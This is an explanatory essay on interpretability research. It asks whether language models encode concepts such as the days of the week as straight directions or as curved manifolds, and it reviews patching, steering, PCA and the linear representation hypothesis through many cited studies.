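# Testing by intervention whether a neural representation is a curved manifold or a linear direction

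## The weekday circle, and how a model's internal state is edited

Mechanistic interpretability studies how trained neural networks compute their outputs. One basic question is how a language model represents a concept. Much of the field's work assumes that a concept is a straight direction, and that the further the model's internal state lies along it, the more of the concept is present. Some concepts do not seem to fit this assumption. In several models, the internal states for the seven days of the week lie in calendar order around a circle, with Sunday next to Monday, and researchers have reported helices for numbers and other curves elsewhere. To test whether a model uses such a shape, researchers edit the internal state partway through a computation and see how the output changes.

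### Activations, logits and centroids

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. The vector at one layer and one token position is an activation. The running activation at a position, to which every layer adds its output, is the residual stream. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, write the update at position $i$ and layer $l$ as

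$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + m_i^l .$$

Here $a$ is the output of attention, the component that brings in information from other positions, and $m$ is the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the activation into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. It then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

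Attention passes information only from earlier positions to later ones. In the prompt "Two days from Monday is", the activation at "Monday" therefore contains nothing about the word "is", and the model has to carry the day forward to the final position, where it produces its answer. An experimenter can edit the representation of the day at either position.

An activation contains information about grammar, tone and position in the sentence as well as the day. To isolate the day, researchers average the activations over many prompts that share it, which gives that day's centroid. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, put all seven days into 20 sentence templates such as "On Monday, she missed her train." Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, instead group prompts by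 answer, so "What is two days after Monday?" and "What is three days after Sunday?" both count towards Wednesday. A "Wednesday centroid" can therefore represent either the day mentioned in the text or the day the model is about to name.

### How the circle comes into view

Nobody can look at thousands of dimensions directly. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a cloud of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Plotting the points along the first two or three directions preserves as much of the variation as any projection with that many dimensions can.

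In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) applied PCA to the activations of two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, at the weekday token in 49 prompts of the form "Two days from Monday is". At many layers, the days formed a circle in the top two components. In the older model GPT-2, the circle lay in the second and third components, while the first tracked a kind of intensity that appeared as the radius in the plot; Engels and colleagues suggest thinking of the whole shape as a cone. When Gupta and colleagues varied the clock time along with the day, the first component mostly encoded clock time, and the circle again lay in the second and third. PCA ranks directions only by variance, so a plot of the top components can leave out a direction on which the model relies heavily.

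Gupta and colleagues looked for the shortest closed tour through the seven weekday centroids in the full residual stream, so the result does not depend on which projection is plotted. The shortest tour visited the days in calendar order. Seven points allow 360 closed tours, so a chance arrangement would rarely produce this result. The ring is slightly uneven, with neighbouring centroids between 44 and 60 degrees apart in one set of prompts, compared with about 51 degrees in a regular heptagon.

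### Patching and steering

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser tool for teaching interpretability to non-experts. The paper divides interpretability techniques into observational ones, such as PCA plots, which show what a model represents, and interventional ones, which change an activation to show what the model uses.

The simplest intervention is activation patching, for which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out a procedure. Run the model on a source prompt, say "Two days from Friday is", and save the activation at "Friday" at some layer. Then run it on a destination prompt, "Two days from Monday is", but at the same layer overwrite the activation at "Monday" with the saved one:

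$$h_{\text{dest}} \leftarrow h_{\text{source}} .$$

The remaining layers then finish the computation. If the model now answers "Sunday" instead of "Wednesday", the saved activation was enough to change the answer. Usually the output is somewhere between what the two prompts would give unedited, so researchers often report a logit difference, for instance how much the new answer's score has risen relative to the old one's.

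A patch traces only what differs between the prompts, and its success shows that the activation was sufficient for the behaviour, but not that it was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda treat necessity as a separate test, which overwrites an activation in a run that works and checks whether the behaviour breaks. Even that test can mislead, because some models contain backup components that take over when the usual ones fail. A more basic problem is that patching a whole activation can't reveal the shape of the representation. It replaces everything at once, so it would succeed equally well whether the day was represented on a line, in a plane or on a ring.

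A subspace patch is more selective. It replaces the activation's coordinates along a few chosen directions and leaves the rest alone. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, write it as

$$h = h_o + R\,(R^{\top} h_c - R^{\top} h_o),$$

where $h_o$ is the activation in the original run, $h_c$ is the one from the run that supplies the new value, and $R$ is a matrix whose $k$ columns are perpendicular unit vectors. The product $R^{\top}h$ reads off an activation's $k$ coordinates in the subspace, so the formula removes the old coordinates and writes in the new ones. With $k=1$ the patch acts on a single direction; with $k=2$ it can act on exactly the plane of the weekday circle.

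The columns of $R$ can come from PCA or from training. Feucht and colleagues trained theirs by distributed alignment search, an optimisation that adjusts $R$ to make patches produce the outputs a hypothesis predicts. For weekdays, the best subspace at the final token had eight dimensions, the most they allowed. This doesn't show that the model needs eight dimensions, because a larger subspace can do everything a smaller one can.

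Engels and colleagues used a stricter variant. They computed the new day's ideal position on a circle, $(\cos(2\pi\alpha/7), \sin(2\pi\alpha/7))$ for day number $\alpha$, and wrote that point into the plane instead of copying values from a second run. They set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts, because other parts might also encode the day and compete with the edit. In early layers, this moved the answer almost as far as patching the whole activation. However, Heimersheim and Nanda note that replacing activations with averages tends to push a model further from its normal operating range than copying from a real run does.

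Steering adds a vector where patching overwrites one. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, took the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting prompts, such as one about love and one about hate, and added it to the activations of other prompts. Rimsky and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged such differences over hundreds of prompt pairs to reduce noise, and *From Weights to Activations* (2026), an overview of steering methods, places both beside the now common difference between two class means. For weekdays that is the difference between two centroids:

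$$h \leftarrow h + \lambda\,(c_{\text{Fri}} - c_{\text{Mon}}).$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the edit covers the whole distance from Monday to Friday, and at smaller values it stops partway along the straight line between them. For a given $\lambda$, the edit adds the same vector to the activation on every prompt. Moving along a straight line in this way is called linear steering.

### Drawing a curve through seven points

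The alternative, manifold steering, follows the ring. A manifold is a space that looks flat from close up, such as a curve or a surface. A position along it is given by an intrinsic coordinate, which on a circle is the angle. Manifold steering requires a curve to follow, but the averaged data provide only seven points.

One way to get a curve is regression onto sines and cosines. For weekdays the model of the data would be

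$$h(u) \approx \mu + p\cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi u}{7}\right) + q\sin\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi u}{7}\right),$$

with $u$ the day number and the vectors $\mu$, $p$ and $q$ chosen to miss the activations by as little as possible. The result is a circle or an ellipse and always lies in a plane. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted numbers in this manner after reducing the activations to 100 dimensions by PCA. They used several periods (2, 5, 10 and 100) and a term that grows in proportion to the number, which draws the circle out into a helix. Engels and colleagues ran the regression the other way round, from the activation to its place on the circle; this is their "circular probe".

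A periodic cubic spline makes fewer assumptions about shape. It is a chain of cubic polynomials, one for each gap between neighbouring days, that passes exactly through every centroid and joins up without a kink, including at the seam between Sunday and Monday. It need not stay in a plane. Gupta and colleagues fitted the spline in the full residual stream, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues, whose construction they followed, first reduced the activations to 64 dimensions. With $\sigma(u)$ for the point on the spline at coordinate $u$, and $c_s$ for the centroid of the day in the prompt, Gupta and colleagues steer by

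$$h \leftarrow h + \sigma(u) - c_s .$$

(Wurgaft and colleagues replace the entire activation with the point on the curve, which also discards whatever else the prompt had put there.) When $u$ is one of the seven days, $\sigma(u)$ is that day's centroid, and the formula becomes the ordinary steering vector from one centroid to another. Linear and manifold steering therefore agree at the known days and can differ only between them. For neighbouring days, the difference is small. On an evenly spaced circle, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Tuesday lies at 90% of the radius from the centre, while the midpoint from Monday to Thursday lies at 22%. Intermediate points between distant days are therefore the most useful for distinguishing the two kinds of path experimentally.

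Those intermediate points are also the least secure part of the construction, because they come from interpolation. A spline will return a position for "halfway from Monday to Tuesday" even if no sentence ever puts the model there, and a different fitting method would return a different position. Engels and colleagues observed that the days in their plots clustered at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between neighbours. For numbers, one can check the interpolation by leaving some out of the fit and seeing where they fall. Kantamneni and Tegmark did this and report that the left-out numbers continued the pattern. The points between weekdays can't be checked this way, because there is no day between Monday and Tuesday to leave out.

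### Two senses of "linear"

The assumption behind most steering work is called the linear representation hypothesis. Engels and colleagues describe it as historically combining two claims, that every representation lies along a one-dimensional line and that a model's internal state is a sum of such representations, with few active at once. The weekday circle bears on the first claim. After an early version of their work prompted a discussion about what "non-linear" should mean, they clarified on the first page that the circle is linear in that it lies in a low-dimensional flat subspace, and non-linear only in that this subspace has more than one dimension.

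The weekday circle needs a plane, because placing Monday to Sunday in order along a single axis would put Sunday as far from Monday as possible. Linear operations can still easily read the day from that plane, so finding a circle does not rule out a linear read-out. Each day has its own direction from the centre. A later layer can score each day by taking the dot product of the activation with that day's direction, and the highest score identifies the day.

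Chris Olah drew the same distinction in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), informal notes from the AI company's interpretability team, and conceded that the team's earlier definition had conflated the two ideas. He proposed calling a representation linear if features that are present together add up as vectors and a more intense feature is the same vector made longer. A feature can meet both conditions without being one-dimensional, but each point of its manifold must lie on a ray from a common origin, so that distance along the ray gives the intensity and a change of angle gives a change of meaning. The cone in GPT-2 looks much like this. Olah thought the additive property mattered far more than one-dimensionality, because most interpretability methods would need little change to handle multidimensional features, whereas a failure of addition would reopen basic questions about how to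 interpret a network's weights.

Linear steering requires more than linearity in Olah's sense. The straight path from Monday to Thursday is linear in that sense because it stays in the plane of the circle, but it leaves the circle between the two days.

### From a picture to an account

A clear circle in a plot shows that the day can be read from the activation, but not that the model's later layers read it. GPT-2 has a circle of weekdays but solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems, while Mistral 7B solved 31. Gupta and colleagues cite work in which such shapes arise from statistical regularities in the training data, so a ring would appear whether or not the model used it. Llama-3.1-8B is a stronger example because it has the ring at the weekday token and does well at weekday sums, yet Feucht and colleagues found that it answers such questions by ordinary addition. To find the month six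 months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February.

The ring can be interpreted in four ways. On the single-direction account, a concept's value is the activation's position along one straight axis. On the flat-subspace account, the concept takes up several straight dimensions, and later layers read them linearly. On the separate-states account, which Gupta and colleagues favour for weekdays, each day is a distinct state and the space between the days represents nothing. On the manifold account, which Wurgaft and colleagues defend, the concept is a position on a continuous curve or surface, and the model uses that position.

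## The case for straight directions

The single-direction and flat-subspace accounts both come from the linear representation hypothesis. The idea behind it was already present in 2013, when Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector from "king" to "queen" nearly matched the one from "man" to "woman", so adding one "gender vector" could turn a male word into its female counterpart. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) credit Elhage and colleagues with popularising the hypothesis in its present form in 2022. They count 612 papers that had used the phrase by December 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify their tools and do not test it.

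A single counterexample would refute the strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, but hardly any result could refute the weak version, that some features are. Lee and colleagues argue that the claim becomes testable only once a researcher specifies the model, the layer, the definition of the feature and the dataset.

The hypothesis is appealing for two reasons. First, if features are directions, a network can hold more features than it has neurons, because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. The features interfere slightly with one another as a result. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) traces this idea, called superposition, to Elhage and colleagues. Second, if a concept is a direction, one vector is enough both to measure it and to change it.

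### Why a network would use directions

Much of a transformer's computation is matrix multiplication. An MLP starts by computing $z = Wh + b$, where each entry of $z$ is the dot product of the activation $h$ with one row of $W$, plus a constant. Each neuron measures how far the activation extends in one direction. Işık's (2026) Stanford teaching slides, *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Superposition*, illustrate this with the name Michael Jordan. One row detects "Michael", another "Jordan" and another the full name, and a second matrix then writes "plays basketball" into the output. Such a layer needs little computation to pick up a concept that lies along a direction.

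Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, adds that transformers regularly rescale their activations, which changes an activation's length but largely preserves its direction. Training may therefore favour representations that encode information in direction. These arguments establish at most a tendency, because an MLP applies a nonlinear function after the matrix product, and many neurons together can respond to a curved region even though each one starts from a dot product.

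At the output, the argument is stronger. The model gives each word $y$ in its vocabulary a vector $u_y$, and the word's logit is $h^{\top}u_y$. The probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits, so the log of the ratio between two of them is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = h^{\top}\left(u_{\text{queen}} - u_{\text{king}}\right).$$

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, built their theory on this formula. Researchers had used "linear" in three senses: word pairs that differ in a concept differ along one shared direction, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it. Park and colleagues proved that these senses are connected. If "queen" minus "king", "woman" minus "man" and all similar differences are parallel, then one direction predicts the choice within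 every such pair. Under further conditions, there is also a steering vector that makes the female word steadily more likely without changing unrelated choices, such as English or French.

The theorems don't show that any particular concept meets the opening condition. Park and colleagues tested that separately in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 and found shared directions for a variety of concepts. The theory covers only concepts with two values, and Lee and colleagues point out that it applies only to the last layer, just before the model computes its logits. Researchers usually patch the weekday circle much earlier. Still, however curved the circle is in those earlier layers, the model's final step scores each day's name by a dot product with that name's own vector.

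A failure to find a direction may also reflect a badly chosen feature. Lee and colleagues describe work by Nanda and colleagues on a model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes trained to distinguish black pieces from white ones were between 62% and 75% accurate. Accuracy reached 99% when the probes instead distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's. The board state had looked nonlinear only because the researchers had described it in the wrong terms. This is a fair defence of the hypothesis, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because a critic can never try every description.

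### Three linear forms and what they predict

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls the hypothesis "not one hypothesis but a family". Three versions matter here for a concept with several values. In the first, the concept is represented by a single direction; in the second, by a flat subspace; and in the third, each value has its own direction. Park and colleagues (2025) developed the third version in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* for features without a natural opposite, such as "is an animal". They represent a category as a polytope, a flat-sided solid such as a pyramid.

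Steering can distinguish these forms. The predictions below follow from simple arithmetic on idealised weekdays. The single axis runs from Monday at 0 to Sunday at 6. The flat subspace is the plane of a circle on which the days are evenly spaced, and later layers score each day by its direction from the centre. In the last row, the seven directions are perpendicular and equally long.

| Linear form | Equal steps along a vector | Monday-to-Friday vector added to Wednesday | Halfway from Monday to Thursday |
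|---|---|---|---|
| One axis | The value changes by equal amounts | Sunday, four days later | Between Tuesday and Wednesday |
| Flat plane with a circle | Each day's score changes at a constant rate | Thursday | Tuesday and Wednesday tie, narrowly ahead of the rest |
| One direction per day | Monday's score falls and Friday's rises; the others stay level | Wednesday and Friday tie | Monday and Thursday tie, and no other day gains |

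The same vector means "four days later" from every starting day only if the days lie along a single axis. On a circle, the direction of "later" changes from day to day, so a fixed vector can move one day forwards and another backwards. If each day has its own direction, the vector from Monday to Friday means "more Friday and less Monday" from any starting day. This resembles the separate-states account, except that a point halfway between two days still has a definite meaning, an even split between them.

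The right-hand column matters for interpreting experiments on intermediate points. A straight edit from Monday to Thursday can make Tuesday and Wednesday appear in the output even when the read-out is entirely linear, because the midpoint of the line is on their side of the circle. But the midpoint is also close to the centre, so all the scores are small and the model should be unsure. Intermediate days in the output therefore do not by themselves show that the model uses a curve.

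All these predictions are about scores at the point where a layer reads the concept. Experimenters measure the output after further layers, whose nonlinear steps can make a linear response curved.

### When several dimensions are one feature

A defender of the single-direction account might say that the weekday plane is just two ordinary one-dimensional features. Engels and colleagues proposed a definition to test such claims. They call a feature with several coordinates reducible if its axes can be rotated and shifted, and its coordinates split into two groups, $a$ and $b$, so that the feature is either separable or a mixture.

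It is separable if the two groups are statistically independent,

$$p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b).$$

Their example is a place's latitude and longitude, which they treat as independent. A feature is a mixture if its cases divide into two non-overlapping sets, and in one of them $b$ stays at zero while $a$ varies. Dog breed would be a mixture if the model gave each breed its own axis and used one axis at a time. A feature that is neither separable nor a mixture is irreducible.

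A circle fails both conditions. A point at its far right must have a height near zero, so the two coordinates depend on each other, and rotating the axes does not remove the dependence. No narrow straight band through the circle contains most of the points either. Real data rarely meet such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how closely the data meet them, using two indices. One is the smallest amount of information that the two coordinates share under any rotation, and the other is the largest fraction of points that fit into a narrow band. The weekday points in GPT-2 looked less reducible than typical groups of features on both indices.

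This counts against splitting the plane into two independent axes. It does not rule out the flat-subspace account, because reducibility describes how activations are distributed, not how later layers use them. The test also used only two principal components, so it would have missed any separate directions for each day outside that plane.

### What steering has achieved

Researchers have changed a model's sentiment, truthfulness and willingness to refuse requests by adding vectors to its activations. But any large disturbance might change the output, whatever its direction. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) tested this possibility in two small models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. At each layer, Srivastav ran PCA on activations from 20,000 pairs of translated sentences and kept the one component that best separated the two languages. Srivastav then added a multiple of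 that component during generation and compared the result with the effect of adding random vectors of the same length.

At layer 18 of Qwen, steering an English prompt towards Chinese produced output in which 99.4% of the characters were Chinese, compared with 2.7% for random vectors. Steering in the opposite direction along the language axis cut the Chinese share from 89.0% to 0.1%, while random vectors cut it only to 86.6%. Steering between English and Spanish also worked, so the effect does not depend on a change of script. In one Llama example, steering turned a Spanish refusal of a harmful request into an English refusal. In Llama's late layers, random vectors also caused some drift, so the control was weaker there. In both models, steering at the final layer led to repetitive text.

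The comparison with random vectors used a push five times the average distance between the two languages along the axis. If the read-out is linear, a push that large should still give Chinese, since everything beyond a flat boundary counts as Chinese. But a test with two languages can't reveal a curve, because any two centroids lie on a straight line. The study is strong evidence that direction matters, but it provides little information about how a model arranges a concept with seven values.

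Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured how the response grows with the strength of the push. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct yes-or-no questions about five personas, among them a psychopathic and a narcissistic one, and steered with the difference between two class means. They also put up to 128 example answers in the prompt, which draw the model towards the persona without any edit. If the persona is a direction, each unit of steering should add a fixed amount to the log odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of an answer that fits the persona. Their full model is

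$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

where $m$ is the steering strength, $N$ is the number of examples in the prompt, and the other four quantities are constants fitted to the data. On steering strengths left out of the fit, predicted and observed probabilities correlated at 0.98.

The equation implies two of the predictions for a single axis: equal steps have equal effects, and the same vector has the same effect from different starting points, which here come from different numbers of examples. Both predictions apply to log odds, not probabilities. A shift of 2 in the log odds raises a probability of 50% to about 88%, but one of 95% only to about 99%. If the representation is straight, the probability curve should therefore flatten near 0 and 100%. However, Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages over many questions, which can hide large differences between prompts, and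 their concepts again had only two values.

Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, studied a concept with many values, the degree to which a verb favours one of two forms, as in "I gave her a book" and "I gave a book to her". A model that has just read one form becomes more likely to use it again, an effect called priming. Zhou and colleagues ran the model on sets of priming sentences that shared a verb and a form, and averaged its activations into 2,200 steering vectors for 22 verbs. Adding such a vector at the verb of a new sentence, from the middle layers onwards, reproduced the priming.

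They then edited the verb's lean inside the steering vector before adding it. After reducing the vectors to 50 principal components, they fitted a regression that predicts the lean from a vector's coordinates $z$. Its coefficients $\beta$ define a single direction. To give a vector a new lean, they made the shortest move that changes the prediction from $\hat\eta$ to the target $\eta^*$:

$$\Delta z = \frac{\eta^* - \hat\eta}{\lVert\beta\rVert^2}\,\beta .$$

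The predictions are on a transformed scale because the lean must stay between 0 and 1. Without an edit, verbs that leaned towards the "to" form pushed the new sentence further towards it. When Zhou and colleagues replaced each lean $b$ with $1-b$, the relation reversed. When they gave every verb the same extreme lean, the differences between verbs almost disappeared. They report these results for Llama-2-13B and saw no qualitative difference in two smaller Llama models.

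Reversing the verbs' leans sets 22 different targets, and the output followed them in order. The single-direction account predicts this graded control, which a switch between two states would not produce. However, Zhou and colleagues did not try a curved edit, and they acknowledge that a linear read-out may miss variables that a model encodes nonlinearly. A verb's lean also runs from one extreme to the other without returning to its start, so it is a more natural candidate for an axis than the day of the week.

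### When steering vectors fail

Steering is much less dependable than these successes suggest. Braun reviews findings, chiefly by Tan and colleagues, that a vector which works on average may have no effect on some prompts and the opposite of the intended effect on others, and that some behaviours hardly respond. He tested Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, using vectors averaged over contrasting examples. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences between positive and negative training activations pointed the same way, and when the two groups lay further apart along the resulting vector. Braun concludes that unreliable vectors are straight approximations to behaviours that the model represents nonlinearly.

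Defenders of straight directions can reply that strong steering may push the activation to places, or give it a norm (a length), that the model never produces by itself. Bigelow and colleagues found a regular response only for strengths between about −3 and 3 for some personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for others. Another reply is that researchers may have estimated the direction badly. When steering had no clear effect in another model, phi-4-mini-instruct, Bigelow and colleagues listed possible causes that included a nonlinear representation, a poor method for building the vector, and a model that lacks the concept altogether.

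Braun's data are some evidence against poor estimation as a general explanation for the failures. He built vectors from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions, but they performed about equally well overall and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. If estimation errors were the main problem, we would expect changing the prompt to fix some of the failures.

In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) defend straight directions without attributing steering failures to bad estimation. They keep concepts as straight directions but drop the assumption that independent concepts are perpendicular, since a space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ perpendicular directions. A steering vector for one concept then affects others too. Whether this helps or hinders steering depends on the mix of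 concepts in the prompt, which one cannot recover from the activations, so even a well-aligned vector will work on some prompts and fail on others. Gao and colleagues report finding the geometry they predict across 100 concepts and several models. They also cite Bas and Novak, who found, contrary to Braun's result, that separation between the groups did not consistently predict steering success.

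Uneven steering is weak evidence for curvature, because overlapping straight directions would produce it too. Braun's thesis evaluates a single linear method, so his conclusion about nonlinear representations is inferred from the cases where that method fails. A direct test would check whether an edit along a fitted curve succeeds on a behaviour where the straight edit fails.

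## The case for a curved manifold

A direction is a natural way to represent how strongly something, such as French text or a sad tone, is present. Many concepts also have a value. A date, for example, has a particular day and month, and 3 March is closer to 4 March than to 3 September. On the manifold account, a model represents such a value as a position on a curve or surface, with close values at close positions.

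### What counts as a representation manifold

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, define a feature as a metric space, which is a set of values $Z$ with a distance $d$ between any two of them. For dates, $Z$ is a circle of 365 days, and the distance is the number of days the shorter way round. They write the activation for an input $x$ as a sum over the features present in it:

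$$\Psi(x) = \sum_f \rho_f(x)\,\phi_f\big(z_f(x)\big).$$

Here $\rho_f$ is how strongly feature $f$ is present, $z_f(x)$ is its value, and $\phi_f$ maps that value to a unit vector. The representation manifold is the set of vectors that $\phi_f$ produces for the values in $Z$. The map must be continuous, so that a small change in the value moves the vector only a little, and one-to-one, so that no two values share a vector. If $Z$ is closed and bounded, the inverse map is also continuous, so nearby points on the manifold represent nearby values. A circle of values becomes a loop, and a range of dates becomes an open curve.

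The ordinary linear representation hypothesis is the special case in which $\phi_f$ always gives the same vector. The general formula is still linear in Olah's sense, with the intensity $\rho_f$ scaling a vector along its ray. In Anthropic's notes, Olah adds that the usual evidence for straight directions therefore remains valid. Probing or steering for one fixed value, such as Tuesday, involves only a single ray, and so a single direction.

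The definition doesn't settle whether a model represents weekdays as a curved manifold or as separate states. Seven separate values also form a metric space, and their image is seven separate points, as the separate-states account describes. The manifold account requires the stronger claim that the concept is continuous. Olah's example of evidence for this claim is a model that represents "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday.

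Modell and colleagues also connect distances in the concept with distances in the model. They assume that for nearby values, the cosine similarity of the two vectors is a smooth, decreasing function $g$ of the squared distance $d^2$. The squared gap between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, and for small $d$ that similarity is about $1 + g'(0)\,d^2$. The vectors therefore lie about $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\,d$ apart. Adding up many small steps gives their theorem,

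$$L(\gamma) = \sqrt{-2g'(0)}\;L(\eta),$$

where $\eta$ is a path through the concept and $\gamma$ is the matching path on the manifold. Length along the curve is proportional to distance in the concept, even where the curve bends so much that straight-line distance is misleading.

Modell and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between calendar distance and estimated length along the loop for dates of the year in an OpenAI text-embedding model. For the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2, the order along the curve was almost perfect, but the spacing was uneven, with recent years further apart. The fit became close (0.99) when they measured the gap between years on the scale $\log(2019 - \text{year})$, which counts back from GPT-2's release. This scale is plausible, but they chose it after the simpler one had failed, so the evidence is stronger for the order than for the spacing.

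### How text produces curves

The frequency with which two months appear near each other in text depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, show that this regularity is enough to produce a circle. They write it as

$$P_{ij} = P_i\,P_j\,C\big(\text{dist}(x_i, x_j)\big),$$

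where $P_i$ is the frequency of word $i$, $P_{ij}$ is the frequency of the pair, and $C$ depends only on the distance between the two words' positions in the cycle. Weekdays follow a similar pattern. According to Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, an interpretability company's post about the work of Wurgaft and colleagues, "Monday" occurs with "Sunday" and "Tuesday" more often than with other days.

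Simple word-embedding models such as word2vec learn only from these pair frequencies. Their vectors reproduce the leading eigenvectors of a normalised table of the frequencies, which are the strongest patterns in it. For evenly spaced words on a cycle, each row of the table is the row above shifted by one place, and sine and cosine waves are eigenvectors of any such table. With positions $x$ running from −1 to 1 around the cycle, a word's vector is therefore proportional to

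$$\big(a_1\cos \pi x,\; a_1\sin \pi x,\; a_2\cos 2\pi x,\; a_2\sin 2\pi x,\; \dots\big).$$

The first pair of coordinates traces a circle. In the calendar data, the later amplitudes are smaller, so the later pairs add ripples that bend the curve out of the plane. Seven days allow three pairs, or six dimensions. The weekday loop that Modell and colleagues plotted for Mistral 7B has this shape, round in the top two principal components and weaving up and down in the third. The flat-subspace account can explain the ripples by adding dimensions, since any seven points fit into a flat space of six.

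When Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences between months from the statistics of English Wikipedia, the embeddings still placed the months in order around a circle (the plot omits May). Words such as "ski" and "beach" also vary with the season, so their co-occurrences with individual months still contain information about the order. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover it, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

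Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found a circle of months in a different kind of model, an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then reconstructs it. They trained it on lists of which of 10,000 common words occurred in a passage of Wikipedia. The months formed a circle when the compressed version had 1,000 dimensions. Overlap between the word vectors helped the reconstruction, because "December" in the input raised the estimate for "Christmas". With enough extra dimensions, the vectors for the months became nearly perpendicular and the circle disappeared.

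This autoencoder's circle comes from the data and the need to compress it. The autoencoder's task doesn't require calendar arithmetic, such as finding the month three months after October, and no later step uses a month's position on the circle for that purpose. A language model could acquire its weekday ring in the same way and never use it in a computation.

Other circles do come from computation. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to add numbers on a cycle, like hours on a clock. Each pair of numbers appeared only once, so there was no co-occurrence pattern to copy, yet the numbers formed circles. The network still got 94% of answers right when the researchers kept only the sine and cosine coordinates of those circles, but accuracy fell to 3% when they removed only those coordinates. They suggest comparing a shape with the co-occurrences in the data. If the two match, the model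 probably inherited the shape from the data, and if they don't, the task probably produced it. This test is inconclusive for weekdays, because their co-occurrences in text form a cycle and a model could also use a cycle to add them. Even in the addition network, the sine and cosine are ordinary linear coordinates, so the flat-subspace account describes this circle just as well.

Training text cannot account for every such shape. In one task, Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words to the points of a grid and prompted the model with a random walk over it. The activations took on the grid's layout, which the model could only have learned from the prompt. The researchers take this as evidence that the shape constrains the output whether the model learned it in training or from the prompt, although the prompt has its own statistics about which words appear next to each other.

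### Why bending could be useful

Modell and colleagues give a reason why a curve could be more useful to a network than a straight line, even if the line would preserve the order. If the days of the week lie on a straight line from Monday to Sunday, a linear read-out can only rise or fall along it, so it can't be high for Wednesday and low for both Monday and Friday. If the line is bent into an arc, a linear read-out can separate the middle from the two ends. More generally, a linear read-out can compute any polynomial of degree $p$ in the value $z$ if the curve has coordinates proportional to $1, z, z^2, \dots, z^p$, and such a curve has to bend through many dimensions.

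Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, found a curved representation that linear probes could still read. They prompted Llama-3.2-1B with long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution until the model's predictions for the next number matched that distribution. As the mean went from 300 to 700, the activations followed a curve. Linear probes distinguished nine values of the mean, with accuracy ranging from 0.87 in the first layer to 0.99 in the last. However, a probe trained to separate 300 from 350 worked progressively worse further along the curve. The mean had no single axis, which counts against the single-direction account. But the argument from polynomials and the success of the probes both concern linear read-outs, so they support the flat-subspace account as much as the manifold account.

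### Steering as a choice of metric

Wurgaft and colleagues build a theory of steering on these ideas. A gradual edit from Monday to Thursday follows some path $\pi(t)$ through activation space, with $t$ running from 0 to 1. They propose that a good edit takes the shortest path, where length depends on a metric $G$:

$$\text{length}(\pi) = \int_0^1 \sqrt{v^{\top} G\,v}\;dt, \qquad v = \frac{d\pi}{dt}.$$

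Here $v$ is the velocity along the path, and $G$ takes its value at the point the path has reached. The matrix $G(h)$, called the metric, sets the penalty for a small step from the activation $h$ in any direction. The integral adds up these penalties. A shortest path is called a geodesic, and each choice of metric gives a different way to steer.

The **flat metric** is $G_I = I$, the identity matrix. Every step has its ordinary length everywhere, so geodesics are straight lines and steering along them is linear steering.

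The **density metric** makes steps cheap where the unedited model's activations are common and expensive where they are rare:

$$G_E(h) = \frac{1}{\alpha e^{-E(h)} + \beta}\,I.$$

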